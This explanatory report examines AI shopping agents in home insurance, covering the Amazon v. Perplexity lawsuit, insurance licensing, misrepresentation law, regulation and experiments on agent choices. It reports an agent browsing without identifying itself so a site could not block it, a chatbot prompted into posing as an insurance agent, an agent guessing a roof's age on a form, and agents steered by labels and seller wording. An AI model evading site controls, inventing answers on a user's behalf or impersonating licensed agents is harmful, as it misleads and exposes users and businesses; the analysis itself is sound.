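In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store. A label identifying the Assistant as an AI agent would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to have Comet send one. Amazon similarly complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

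Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's AI agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

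Smith (2026) wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The federal law punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. It concluded that the user was, with the Assistant's help. It held that the Assistant itself could not be, because it is a tool and the law applies to people and companies. On the evidence before it, the court found that Perplexity was not accessing them either, because only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions.

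Because the Act is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favor. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading could make shoppers guilty of a crime for helping Perplexity. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the reversal in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, having earlier called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents.

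Amazon also made an argument much like Insurify's, that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. The court found this harm too abstract to support an injunction, partly because shoppers had chosen to use the Assistant. A hidden $20,000 deductible is a more concrete harm, but the homeowner would bear most of that cost, and Insurify would have to show how it had been harmed itself.

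The decision is narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) also distinguishes a website's own rules from the computer-crime laws. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling may give AI developers only "a measure of protection".

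On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon changed its approach. It filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter because the court said it was not deciding what would happen "on a different record or new facts". The lawsuit has not yet settled how far a website's terms can bind an AI agent's maker.

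A contract claim could be harder for an insurer than for Amazon. Amazon's customers have accounts and have agreed to its conditions, as Amazon reminds Muse users in the message it shows them. Someone looking for a home insurance quote may have no account, so the insurer would need to make them accept its terms before the form opens. Even then, the agreement would be with the homeowner, whom the insurer presumably hopes to sign up and would hardly want to sue. To hold Meta or OpenAI to the same terms, the insurer would probably have to show that they had agreed too, or find another legal basis. For most insurers, blocking the agent is more practical than a contract claim.

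The ruling binds federal trial courts only in the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states. Those include California and Arizona, where Kin sells insurance, but not Massachusetts, where Insurify is based. The result might also differ for AI agents that don't run on the user's computer. ChatGPT's built-in desktop browser, where Kin's tools work, runs on the user's computer, like Comet. ChatGPT's cloud browser and OpenAI's Dots use remote computers, so a website's owner could argue that OpenAI, rather than the user, is accessing the site. The same argument could apply to Muse if it browses from Meta's computers.

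## What does insurance law require when an AI agent fetches a quote?

US states regulate most insurance sales, and legislators wrote the main laws with human sellers in mind. A homeowner doesn't need a license to shop for insurance, even through an AI agent. The open questions are what the law requires of the companies behind the agent and the website, and what happens to a claim if the agent gave a wrong answer on the form. No US court or insurance regulator seems to have ruled on how these laws apply to a shopper's own AI agent, so for now the answers depend on the wording of the existing laws.

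### Does anyone need a license?

Every state requires a license to "sell, solicit, or negotiate" insurance, according to *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, an article by the US law firm Husch Blackwell. The NAIC's *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005), a template for state laws, defines all three words. Selling means exchanging an insurance contract for money on an insurer's behalf. Soliciting means trying to sell insurance, or urging someone to apply to a particular company for a particular kind of insurance. Negotiating means discussing the terms of a particular policy with a buyer or giving advice on them, but only if the person doing so also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers. States can change the wording, though Arizona's is almost identical.

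The Model Act applies to a "person", meaning an individual or a business. ChatGPT is neither, so the question is whether OpenAI needs a license for what ChatGPT does. Kin's position is simpler, because an insurer doesn't need a producer license to sell its own policies. The exception doesn't cover an insurer's affiliates, so a group that sells through its own agency normally needs a license for the agency.

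An AI agent that only passes on a quote is the least likely to run into legal trouble. Suppose a homeowner asks for Kin's price, and ChatGPT submits the homeowner's answers and reports $4,200 a year. ChatGPT hasn't exchanged a contract or urged the homeowner to apply. It has described the terms of a particular policy, but this shouldn't count as negotiating because OpenAI doesn't sell insurance or obtain it for buyers. That argument would be weaker if ChatGPT began binding policies for its users.

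States have stricter rules for people who work in insurance, and the rules differ. The Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions* treat "giving a quote" as a basic task, collecting a few answers and looking up the rate without using judgment or giving advice. But an agency's unlicensed staff may do it only as an incidental part of their jobs, taking up no more than 10% of their time. Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 836-071-0280* lets an insurer's clerical and administrative staff disclose rates. North Carolina appears to require a license even for giving out standard rates from a computer database, according to the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Activities Requiring a License and Non-licensable Administrative Activities*. None of these rules mentions a shopper's software, but North Carolina's suggests that a regulator could treat reading out a price as part of the sale.

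Comparing quotes is riskier, at least in Florida. Florida Statutes' *License and appointment required* (2024) defines solicitation as trying to persuade someone to buy insurance by, among other things, describing premiums, comparing products, making recommendations or completing applications. An AI agent that shops for home insurance may do all four, so whether it is soliciting depends on whether it is trying to persuade anyone. A table of three quotes that the homeowner asked for looks like information, but if the agent adds that one policy is the best value and offers to continue with the application, that looks much more like persuasion.

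Recommending one company's policy comes closest to the Model Act's definition of soliciting, because "urging" someone to apply doesn't require payment from the insurer. The definition has no exception for impartial advice, though OpenAI could reasonably argue that the law wasn't meant to cover ChatGPT because it works for the shopper and has no interest in which policy they choose. A drafting note exempts general insurance advice that accompanies other professional services, such as legal work or financial planning, but applying that to a chatbot recommending a particular policy would be a stretch.

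Paying the AI company could change the answer. Florida forbids licensed agents and agencies to pay an unlicensed person for a referral if the payment depends on a sale. An agency couldn't safely offer an unlicensed AI company $50 for every policy sold, but a flat fee for each referral would avoid that ban. It is also a felony in Florida to knowingly sell insurance without a license or to knowingly help someone else do so. Insurers therefore have a reason to care about an AI company's licensing status as well as their own.

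### The law firm's experiment

The law firm Husch Blackwell tested a popular chatbot, which it doesn't name, by asking what car insurance to buy for a 2021 BMW X3 in Austin, Texas. The driver worked from home and rarely drove more than ten miles. The chatbot gave average prices, recommended full coverage, listed some insurers to try and suggested a comparison website. The firm compared this to the general advice in a financial magazine.

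The lawyers then told the chatbot to act as their personal insurance agent and said they would rely on its guidance. The chatbot identified itself as an insurance agent and recommended a particular company's policy, with coverage amounts and deductibles. It explained why the policy suited the driver and offered to help with the quote form. The firm thought the exchange closely resembled emailing a licensed agent, and concluded that an objective reviewer could see it as an attempt to sell a certain company's policy.

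The second answer fits the Model Act's definition of soliciting fairly well. Florida also bans unlicensed people from holding themselves out as insurance agents, so the chatbot's description of itself would be a separate problem there if the law attributed it to the company behind the chatbot. But the lawyers asked the chatbot to take that role, and they call their test unscientific. Two prompts to one chatbot show that this can happen, but not how often ordinary shoppers would encounter it.

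The prices also show why a chatbot's advice can be worse than a real quote. The chatbot first gave $3,490 a year as the average for Austin, then estimated that the recommended policy would cost $75 to $110 a month, or $900 to $1,320 a year. A driver with an ordinary record would have good reason to doubt that estimate. Kin's tools avoid this problem because the price comes from Kin, but they don't stop ChatGPT from adding its own advice.

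### If the AI agent guesses the roof's age

A wrong answer can cost a homeowner far more than a wrong estimate, because the insurer may be able to rescind the policy over a material misrepresentation. A misrepresentation is a false statement to the insurer, and it is material if it matters to the insurer's decision to accept the risk or to the price. Rescission cancels the policy as if it had never existed, so the insurer normally refunds the premium and pays no claims.

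Suppose a homeowner in Florida asks an AI agent for a quote and doesn't mention that the roof dates from 2006. The agent enters 2020 as the roof's year. The carrier quotes $4,000 a year instead of $5,000, and the homeowner buys the policy. The dwelling limit is $400,000, and the hurricane deductible is 2% of that, or $8,000. A hurricane then does $30,000 of damage, so the carrier would normally pay $22,000. But the carrier's inspector notices that the roof is much older than the application stated. If the carrier can rescind the policy, the homeowner gets back the $4,000 premium and loses the $22,000.

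A homeowner who told an AI agent to fill in a quote form would find it hard to deny responsibility for its answers. Florida Statutes' *Representations in applications; warranties* (2025) covers statements made "by or on behalf of" the insured, in an application or in negotiations for a policy. That seems to include the agent's answers, even if it was only fetching a quote. The federal E-SIGN Act, which governs electronic contracts, supports the same conclusion. Under the Act, a contract isn't invalid just because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person.

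The carrier must also show that the mistake mattered. Under the Florida statute, a misstatement may prevent recovery if it was fraudulent or material, or if the insurer would not have issued the same policy at the same premium. Here the carrier could point to its filed rates, which set the premium at $5,000 for the older roof. It wouldn't have to prove that it would have refused to insure the house.

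An honest mistake is therefore not a complete defense in Florida. The Florida District Court of Appeal considered such a mistake in *Universal Property and Casualty Insurance Co. v. Johnson* (2013), after a fire destroyed a couple's home. Their application had wrongly denied any felony convictions in the previous ten years. The jury found that the misstatement was unintentional, but the insurer relied on the statute rather than the wording of its policy. Texas courts, by contrast, have generally required the insurer to prove an intent to deceive, so a homeowner there could argue that a guess by software shows no such intent.

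Whether the homeowner confirmed an answer may matter more than who typed it. ChatGPT should ask before it sends sensitive information, but it may not treat the roof's year as sensitive. The homeowner can still catch a wrong guess when reviewing the application. If they sign a page that gives the roof's year as 2020, the agent's guess becomes their own statement. They have a better case if the page never displayed the year, or if the insurer filled it in from its own property data. The wording above the signature also matters. In *Green v. Life & Health of America* (1998), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that an applicant who had answered to the best of his "knowledge and belief" had to meet only that standard. A homeowner who never noticed the roof question could try to rely on that decision, though the insurer would reply that they should have read the form.

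The carrier still needs evidence to rescind a policy. In *Mora v. Tower Hill Prime Insurance Company* (2015), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge's decision to rescind a home policy, citing limited evidence that the owners had misrepresented the condition of their house. In the roof example, the carrier would want the signed application, proof of when the roof was built and the rates it would have charged. If the carrier had an aerial image of the old roof before it issued the policy, the homeowner could argue that it already knew the roof was old.

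At least three records could help reconstruct what happened. The ChatGPT conversation may show that the homeowner never mentioned the roof and that the agent supplied a year anyway. The carrier's system should show what answer it received, though perhaps not whether a person or an agent chose it. The signed application shows what the homeowner accepted. Together, these records could prove that the agent guessed. That would help a homeowner in Texas show that they did not intend to deceive, but it would help much less in Florida.

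The homeowner might then want to recover the loss from the AI company. If a human agent had guessed the roof's age, the homeowner could sue for negligence, and the agent might have professional liability insurance to cover the claim. Utica National, which sells such insurance, tells agencies in *AI Chatbots in Insurance Agencies* that their duties don't change when a chatbot does the work. A licensed marketplace is therefore still responsible for its own chatbot. Husch Blackwell considers it unclear what recourse a consumer would have against an unlicensed AI platform, though its example is a milder error, a chatbot recommending too little coverage.

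British law handles the same mistake less harshly. Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, a consumer has to take reasonable care with an insurer's questions. If they were careless, and the insurer would have charged more but kept the other terms the same, it can reduce the claim in proportion to the premium:

payment = normal claim payment × premium charged ÷ correct premium

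Under a rule like this, the insurer of the Florida house would pay $22,000 × $4,000 ÷ $5,000, or $17,600. The AI agent's guess would lose the homeowner $4,400 instead of the whole claim. If the homeowner had taken reasonable care, the insurer would have to pay in full.

A US homeowner can avoid most of this risk by reading the answers on the application and saving a copy before buying. The carrier can help by making its quote tool return every answer it used, including those from its own data, so a wrong roof age appears next to the price.

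### Credit reports, privacy and notices

A carrier may order reports about the homeowner while the AI agent waits for a price. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit-based insurance scores and reports of past claims, and it lets a carrier obtain them to underwrite insurance without the applicant's written permission. If the AI agent ticks a box to consent to a credit check, the check may therefore be legal under federal law whether or not the tick counts as the homeowner's own consent.

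The Act is much stricter about insurance transactions that the consumer didn't start. That could matter if a homeowner asked for a quote from Kin and the AI agent also requested quotes from five other carriers without being asked. A carrier would normally assume that a person had requested the quote, and it may have no way to tell whether one had.

States can add their own duties. Florida requires an insurer to tell applicants that it is requesting a credit report or score, in the same medium as the application. With an ordinary form, the notice can go on the web page, but a homeowner using an AI agent may see only the conversation. An insurer with a WebMCP tool would therefore be safer putting the notice both on the page and in the tool's result. Florida also bars an insurer from denying a claim because of credit information in public records once a home policy has been in effect for more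 than 90 days.

The federal Act also requires a notice when a report leads to a worse price. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that this can apply to a first policy if the applicant would have paid less had the insurer ignored their credit. The notice must identify the company that supplied the report and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. Suppose someone else's unpaid debt is in the homeowner's credit file and added $600 to the quote. If ChatGPT reports the price but leaves out the notice, the homeowner has no reason to check the file.

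The insurer must give these notices, and it is unclear whether giving them to an AI agent is enough. A human representative's knowledge can sometimes count as the client's, but no court seems to have extended this to a shopper's software. The cautious approach is to show the notices directly to the homeowner before the sale.

The law requires less at the quote stage than Insurify wants, which is for a price always to come with its terms. Florida, for example, requires a policy with a separate hurricane deductible to have a bold warning about it on its face. It also requires insurers to offer a choice of hurricane deductibles before they issue a policy. Those rules get the information to the buyer eventually, but they don't require ChatGPT to show it beside the premium in a comparison. A homeowner could choose the cheapest quote and not see the warning until the policy arrives.

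State laws against unfair and deceptive practices fill part of the gap. If a carrier's tool listed a policy's deductible as $1,000 when the deductible for hurricanes was $20,000, the carrier could be violating these laws, even if $1,000 was accurate for other losses. If the tool returned both deductibles and ChatGPT left one out, the carrier would have a much better defense.

Privacy law also treats the two companies differently. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and related state rules require insurers to explain how they use personal information and limit how they share it with other companies. Those duties apply to Kin but don't clearly apply to OpenAI when a homeowner gives ChatGPT the same birth date and claims history, so OpenAI's own terms and general privacy law matter more there. Husch Blackwell describes a federal lawsuit where a court ordered an AI company to preserve its outputs, including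 chats that users had deleted. Deleting the conversation may therefore not erase the homeowner's details, and it could remove their best record of what the agent did.

### What regulators have said so far

The NAIC's main text on AI is a December 2023 model bulletin about how insurers use it. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* explains that the bulletin focuses on "adverse consumer outcomes" and has no authority by itself, so each state decides whether to adopt it. *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* (Bolivar, 2026) counted 23 states and Washington, D.C., that had adopted it. Twelve states were also testing a tool for evaluating insurers' AI, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is broadening that pilot.

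This work is becoming part of ordinary supervision. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes regulators moving AI governance "from the policy manual into the examination file". An examiner might ask Kin how it tests a model that estimates roof condition. A bad estimate would affect the price whether a person or ChatGPT requested the quote.

Two states where Kin sells insurance issued bulletins on AI in the summer of 2026. The Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026), issued on 22 July, reminds insurers about decisions that affect consumers. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), issued on 12 June, is more useful here because it mentions licensing. It reminds companies that only licensed people may perform certain acts, including soliciting or receiving an application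 or "otherwise aiding" an insurer's business. "Otherwise aiding" is broad enough to cause concern about chatbots, but the bulletin doesn't apply it to a shopper's own AI agent.

Texas also expects a person to review and agree with any "consequential decision" a company makes using AI before the company acts on it. The bulletin doesn't define the term, but a refusal to insure a house would probably qualify. If quotes also qualified, a person would have to approve every price calculated with AI, and carriers that price this way could no longer offer instant quotes. The department probably didn't intend that, but those carriers would have good reason to ask it whether quotes count.

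The bulletin applies to regulated companies and any third party working with them. If an insurer has a ChatGPT app, a regulator could plausibly call OpenAI such a third party. That argument is weaker if the insurer uses WebMCP, which needs no agreement with OpenAI. Texas's expectations may therefore cover less of what ChatGPT does when Kin uses WebMCP, even though the homeowner sees much the same thing.

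Regulators have started to discuss consumers' AI agents in the context of complaints to insurers, where an agent could send one follow-up after another. At the NAIC's summer meeting, the questions for further discussion included how AI agents should be "authenticated and authorized", according to the trade group NAMIC. A carrier that receives a quote request from an agent also needs to know whom the agent represents and what it may agree to. The NAIC's licensing task force would be a natural place to settle who needs a license, but it has been working on a form for reporting why an insurer ended a producer's appointment.

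Bolivar also sees a gap over who earns the commission when a customer buys through a chatbot. The oversight he describes protects consumers and wasn't meant to preserve human agents' income. Kin avoids most of this dispute by selling without outside agents, but an insurer that depends on them has to decide whether to assign one to a customer who came through ChatGPT.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to support their understanding of what they buy. A British insurer that knew AI agents were leaving out its deductibles would have to consider whether customers who used those agents understood their policies, even if its website was clear. In January 2026, the FCA also began a review,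 led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services, including through agents that act for consumers.

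## Will AI agents change what people pay and which insurers they choose?

Nobody has yet published evidence that AI agents have changed home insurance premiums. Surveys measure how many people use AI while shopping, share prices in February 2026 reflected investors' fears, and experiments in simulated shops show how AI agents choose among sellers. So far there are only forecasts of how AI agents will affect premiums, switching and licensed agents.

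### How many people shop for insurance with AI?

JD Power's *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence on Consumers’ Auto and Home Insurance* (2026) has the best figures on how many customers use AI for insurance. It found that 29% of US car and home insurance customers have used AI to research coverage, shop, manage their accounts or check their coverage before a claim. Three quarters of customers don't use it to request quotes. The study uses 8,352 customer evaluations from June and July, before Muse, ChatGPT's site tools or Kin's WebMCP connection existed. It also counts insurers' own chatbots, so it doesn't show how many people send an AI agent to shop.

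Among those who used AI to shop for a new policy, 42% bought one "as a result". Of those who used it to research coverage, 37% changed their policy, though JD Power (2026), an earlier bulletin on the same research, adds that few followed the AI's guidance exactly. These figures rely on customers' own accounts of why they acted. Many people who ask for quotes already intend to buy, so AI can't account for all of the 42%. Two of the study's percentages also conflict. It reports that 29% of customers use AI at all, but that 70% don't use it to manage their accounts, which implies that 30% do. JD Power may have calculated the figures from different groups of customers.

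Use of AI agents is growing fast. Muse had 2.1 million daily users by early October and 5.2 million by the end of November, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026). Nobody has reported how many of those users asked for an insurance quote.

Survey results on trust in AI shopping vary widely with who is surveyed. PYMNTS found that 49% of "interested consumers" would let an AI assistant handle both routine and large purchases, but that figure excludes everyone who isn't interested. In a Vogue Business survey about fashion and beauty, which Sataua (2026) cites in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, only 31% of respondents would hand their shopping to an AI agent, and 72% would not share card details with AI.

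In the JD Power study, insurance customers were most comfortable using AI for billing and for calculating premiums, and least comfortable using it to change a policy, process a claim or handle a service question. Insurance Journal's *Auto and Home Insurance Consumers Getting Used to Using AI* (2026) reports that customers in a November 2025 JD Power survey saw no personal benefit in using AI for major decisions. Kin's connection matches these preferences fairly well, because it fetches a price and leaves the purchase to the homeowner.

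Insurers have published very little about sales. The most useful figure so far comes from Insurify, where 5.7% of new customers discovered the company through AI conversations.

### What did investors expect?

On Monday, 9 February 2026, investors were weighing the news that Insurify had launched its ChatGPT app and OpenAI had approved Tuio's. The S&P 500 Insurance index fell 3.9%, its biggest drop since October, according to the Bloomberg story *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026). Shares in brokers, which arrange policies from other companies, fell much further. Willis Towers Watson (WTW) lost 12% in its worst day since November 2008, Arthur J. Gallagher lost 9.9% and Aon lost 9.3%. The S&P 500 rose 0.5%. *The February 9 Fallacy* (Robinson, 2026) puts the brokers' combined loss at more than $20 billion.

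Brokers' shares stayed down after insurers' shares recovered. Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global that by Thursday's close, an index of large US insurance companies was down 1.3% for the week, slightly less than the S&P 500, while the index of brokers was down 10.7%. Gallagher had lost 17.9%. On 17 April, more than two months later, six large brokers still traded below their closing prices from before the announcements, even though the S&P 500 had gained 2.8%, according to Divine's *Stock Shock*.

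The fall was out of proportion to what the two apps could do. Insurify's app estimated car insurance prices, Tuio's gave quotes for home insurance in Spain, and neither could sell a policy inside ChatGPT. The big brokers earn most of their money from businesses. In March, Gallagher told investors that it had identified only $200 million of premiums as more susceptible to AI, which the analyst Tracy Dolin-Benguigui equated to about 1% of its global revenue. A 17.9% fall makes sense only if investors expected AI to spread to business insurance later. Cindy Chen, an analyst at CreditSights, thought that fear was probably overdone because larger businesses need custom coverage. Even Insurify's co-chief executive said the fall might be an "overreaction".

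The apps may also have been only part of the cause. Johnson (2026), in *AI Fear and Insurance Stocks*, points to Anthropic's release of plugins for its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, the Friday before. The long slump may have another cause. Dolin-Benguigui believes insurance is entering a period of softer prices, and brokers' commissions tend to shrink with premiums.

There seem to be no reports of a comparable fall in brokers' share prices after Meta launched Muse in September, although Muse can do more than either app. Investors may have become less worried, or the prices may already have reflected the threat.

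### How do AI agents choose among sellers?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, let AI agents do all the buying in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers, and 300 others represented businesses such as Mexican restaurants. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

benefit to the customer = value of meeting the need × fit − price

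Fit was 1 if the order included everything the customer had asked for and 0 if anything was missing, so an incomplete order was a pure loss even if it was cheap. Insurance is similar, except that a policy can partly fit the homeowner's needs, and the homeowner may not find out how well it fits until after a storm.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

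The agents also tended to accept the first offer, doing so 60% to 100% of the time across the models, and rarely chose the third. A WebMCP tool can return a price in seconds, while ChatGPT may need minutes to fill in a competitor's form. If ChatGPT behaved like the agents in the experiment, Kin could win customers by being fast even when another carrier was cheaper. A homeowner can guard against this by telling ChatGPT to collect at least three quotes before recommending one.

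*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) isolated the moment of choice. The researchers showed AI agents a mock online shop with eight versions of a product, such as staplers or washing machines. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then measured how each change affected the agents' choices. The table shows what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

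| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. When the researchers also told them to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label.

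The agents also made simple mistakes. When one item was slightly cheaper but otherwise identical to the others, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Larger price gaps reduced these errors, which is reassuring for home insurance, where quotes can differ by hundreds of dollars.

These biases persisted when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page. This is the finding most relevant to Kin, because WebMCP tools and ChatGPT apps return data in much the same form. Switching from screenshots to tools therefore shouldn't be expected to make an agent's choices fairer.

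*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how large a price increase a seller's wording can offset. In 113,472 trials, AI models chose between two closely matched headphones or coffee machines, one of which had an extra sentence in its description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." The researchers raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of wording each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to offset that effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

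On a $4,000 home insurance premium, 21.4% would be $856. Nobody has shown that a sentence could affect a choice of insurer that much, but an insurer could easily try it. Kin could truthfully say in its tool's result that it has more than 250,000 policies, and OpenAI doesn't vet that wording in advance, although it does vet an app's.

All three experiments used fairly old models. Even the 2026 audit mostly tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are several generations behind the GPT-6.1 models that OpenAI has been adding to ChatGPT. Some weaknesses may have shrunk since then. In the simulated market, fake awards and invented reviews had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but often swayed GPT-4o. However, Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models most likely to take the first offer, so a model that improves in one way doesn't necessarily improve in others. The exact percentages shouldn't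 be applied to insurance, but order, labels and wording can probably affect an agent's choice of insurer too, alongside price.

### Will premiums fall?

The simplest economic argument is that easier comparison lowers prices. It can easily lower what an individual homeowner pays. If an owner pays $4,600 a year and an AI agent finds the same coverage elsewhere for $4,200, the owner saves $400 a year by switching, even though neither insurer has cut its rates.

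Lowering premiums in general is harder. Insurers must charge the rates they have filed with the state, so they can't offer discounts on the spot. An insurer that keeps losing customers can file lower rates, but states generally require rates to be high enough to cover expected claims. In Florida or Louisiana, much of the premium pays for hurricane losses and reinsurance (insurance for insurers), neither of which an AI agent can reduce.

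AI agents could lower premiums by reducing the cost of selling insurance. Suppose selling accounts for 15% of a $4,000 premium, or $600, and AI agents cut that by a third. Even if the carrier passed on the whole saving, the premium would fall by only $200, or 5%. The consulting firm Deloitte doubts that the saving would last, because it expects distribution costs to shift to new AI intermediaries and fall on consumers again.

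Scarce coverage also limits what comparison shopping can do in many of Kin's states. Some carriers have stopped or restricted sales of new home policies in places with frequent hurricanes or wildfires, and an owner with an old roof may find only one or two willing to offer a quote. Comparing so few carriers can't create much price competition. An AI agent may help such an owner more by finding a carrier that will insure the house at all than by comparing prices.

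Easy comparison can raise some premiums later. The lowest quote sometimes comes from a carrier that has underestimated a home's risk. If AI agents reliably find those quotes, the carrier will attract homes that cost more to insure than it expected and will eventually have to file higher rates.

### Do AI agents favor cheap policies?

Insurify's objection to Muse was that a price shown alone can make a policy with a much higher deductible look like the better deal. The experiments suggest that AI agents don't automatically buy the cheapest product. In the mock shop, they reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers do, and ratings and reviews also affected their choices. The risk of choosing a policy with a misleadingly low price is greater when the user asks only for the lowest price, or when the agent receives no information about the deductible.

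JD Power (2026) reported in a June press release that only 58% of car insurance customers fully understand their coverage. It also says shoppers who use AI feel more confident in their choices, and suggests AI may be explaining coverage more clearly. But confident shoppers can still be wrong. A better test of understanding would be to ask shoppers what they would have to pay themselves after a storm, then compare their answers with their policies.

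### Will more switching raise insurers' costs?

The same press release reports that about a third of car insurance shoppers use AI to compare coverage, and that these AI users are significantly more likely to switch insurers. That may be partly because people who want to switch put more effort into shopping. No similar figure exists for home insurance.

Car insurance customers who shop now get 3.5 quotes on average, the most in the history of JD Power's study, according to Used Car News' *Study*. But the share of customers who shop fell from 57% to 53% in a year, even as the share of new policies bought digitally rose from 36% to 48% (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Better tools seem to help people who are already shopping, while the decision to start probably depends more on whether a customer's premium has gone up.

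A carrier may have to pay for credit and claims reports for each extra quote. If a shopper gets 3.5 quotes and buys one policy, at most 29% of quotes lead to a sale, compared with at most 10% if an AI agent gets ten. If each quote costs $5, the cost per sale would rise from $17.50 to $50, which is still small beside a $4,000 premium.

Losing customers sooner would cost much more. If a carrier spends $600 to win a customer, that comes to $100 a year if the customer stays for six years, but $200 a year if the customer leaves after three. Meyer Shields, an analyst whom Divine interviewed, expects AI to affect how long customers stay, but only gradually. Raphaël Vullierme, a co-founder of Waniwani, says some businesses already have AI agents that look for new quotes at every renewal. He sells technology for this market, but such agents would suit home insurance too, since homeowners often renew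 without checking other prices.

### Will AI companies decide which insurers people see?

The mock shop offers some support for this worry. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands were never chosen. An update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top and changed which products sold best. An insurer could likewise lose business because an AI company updated its model, even if the insurer's prices stayed the same.

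Buecheler and colleagues point out that the platform, not the seller, controls the order of the options. An AI company could therefore charge insurers for a good position, much as search engines and marketplaces sell advertising. EMARKETER warns that comparison websites got into ChatGPT early and could come between insurers and their customers there, as they already do on the web.

Competition should limit this power as long as people can easily switch between ChatGPT, Muse and other agents. Homeowners can also ask for a carrier by name. Regulation could limit it too. Deloitte, writing mainly about the UK, expects that AI agents that influence people's decisions would count as intermediaries and be regulated as such.

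### Is Kin's bet worth making?

Deloitte criticizes most insurance launches in ChatGPT as "presence rather than performance" because the apps start a conversation and then send the customer to a website to buy. It calls this pattern "converse here, transact elsewhere". In its view, companies are mainly securing visibility and early data about what customers want, and the economics of selling insurance haven't changed much. Nothing in the published sales figures contradicts this view.

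But Deloitte thinks it would work better for insurers to separate their products and pricing from their own websites, so that AI agents can use them anywhere. Deloitte adds that agents can already use insurers' websites "whether insurers enable it or not". Kin's tools are a step toward that separation because they let an agent request a price directly, though they work only on Kin's own pages.

Insurers' public case for ChatGPT is mostly about convenience. *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Liberty Mutual's Tyler Asher, who wants to meet customers "wherever they are". It also describes a motorcycle insurance app from the French broker APRIL that gives people a real quote and lets them buy the policy in the same flow. If that works well, Deloitte's criticism will apply to fewer launches.

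Kin's investment in these tools looks reasonable mainly because it is probably cheap. The tools use a quoting system that Kin already had, so even a modest number of extra sales could cover the cost. Harper's much stronger claim, that Kin will "win the AI shopping experience", is harder to support, because any competitor can add similar tools, and a homeowner comparing three carriers that all have them would choose on price, coverage or reputation.

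### What happens to licensed agents?

Home insurance looks easier to automate than most business insurance. Recamara argues that many people see home insurance as a commodity, so an instant quote in ChatGPT makes a licensed agent's offer to compare options less appealing. Yet people have been slow to give up agents. Shields estimates that direct-to-consumer sales make up only 7% or 8% of home insurance, three decades after the internet first seemed to threaten brokers. JD Power's figure of 47% isn't comparable because it includes all digital purchases of car and home policies.

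The case for licensed agents rests on services beyond the quote, which Recamara lists as assessing complicated risks, helping with claims, combining several policies and knowing about local gaps in coverage. These services are most valuable in the places where Kin operates. An agent in coastal Texas may know that a home policy there excludes wind damage, and which carriers still accept a 20-year-old roof. The case for an agent is weaker for a new house inland, where the owner mostly needs a fair price and a sensible deductible.

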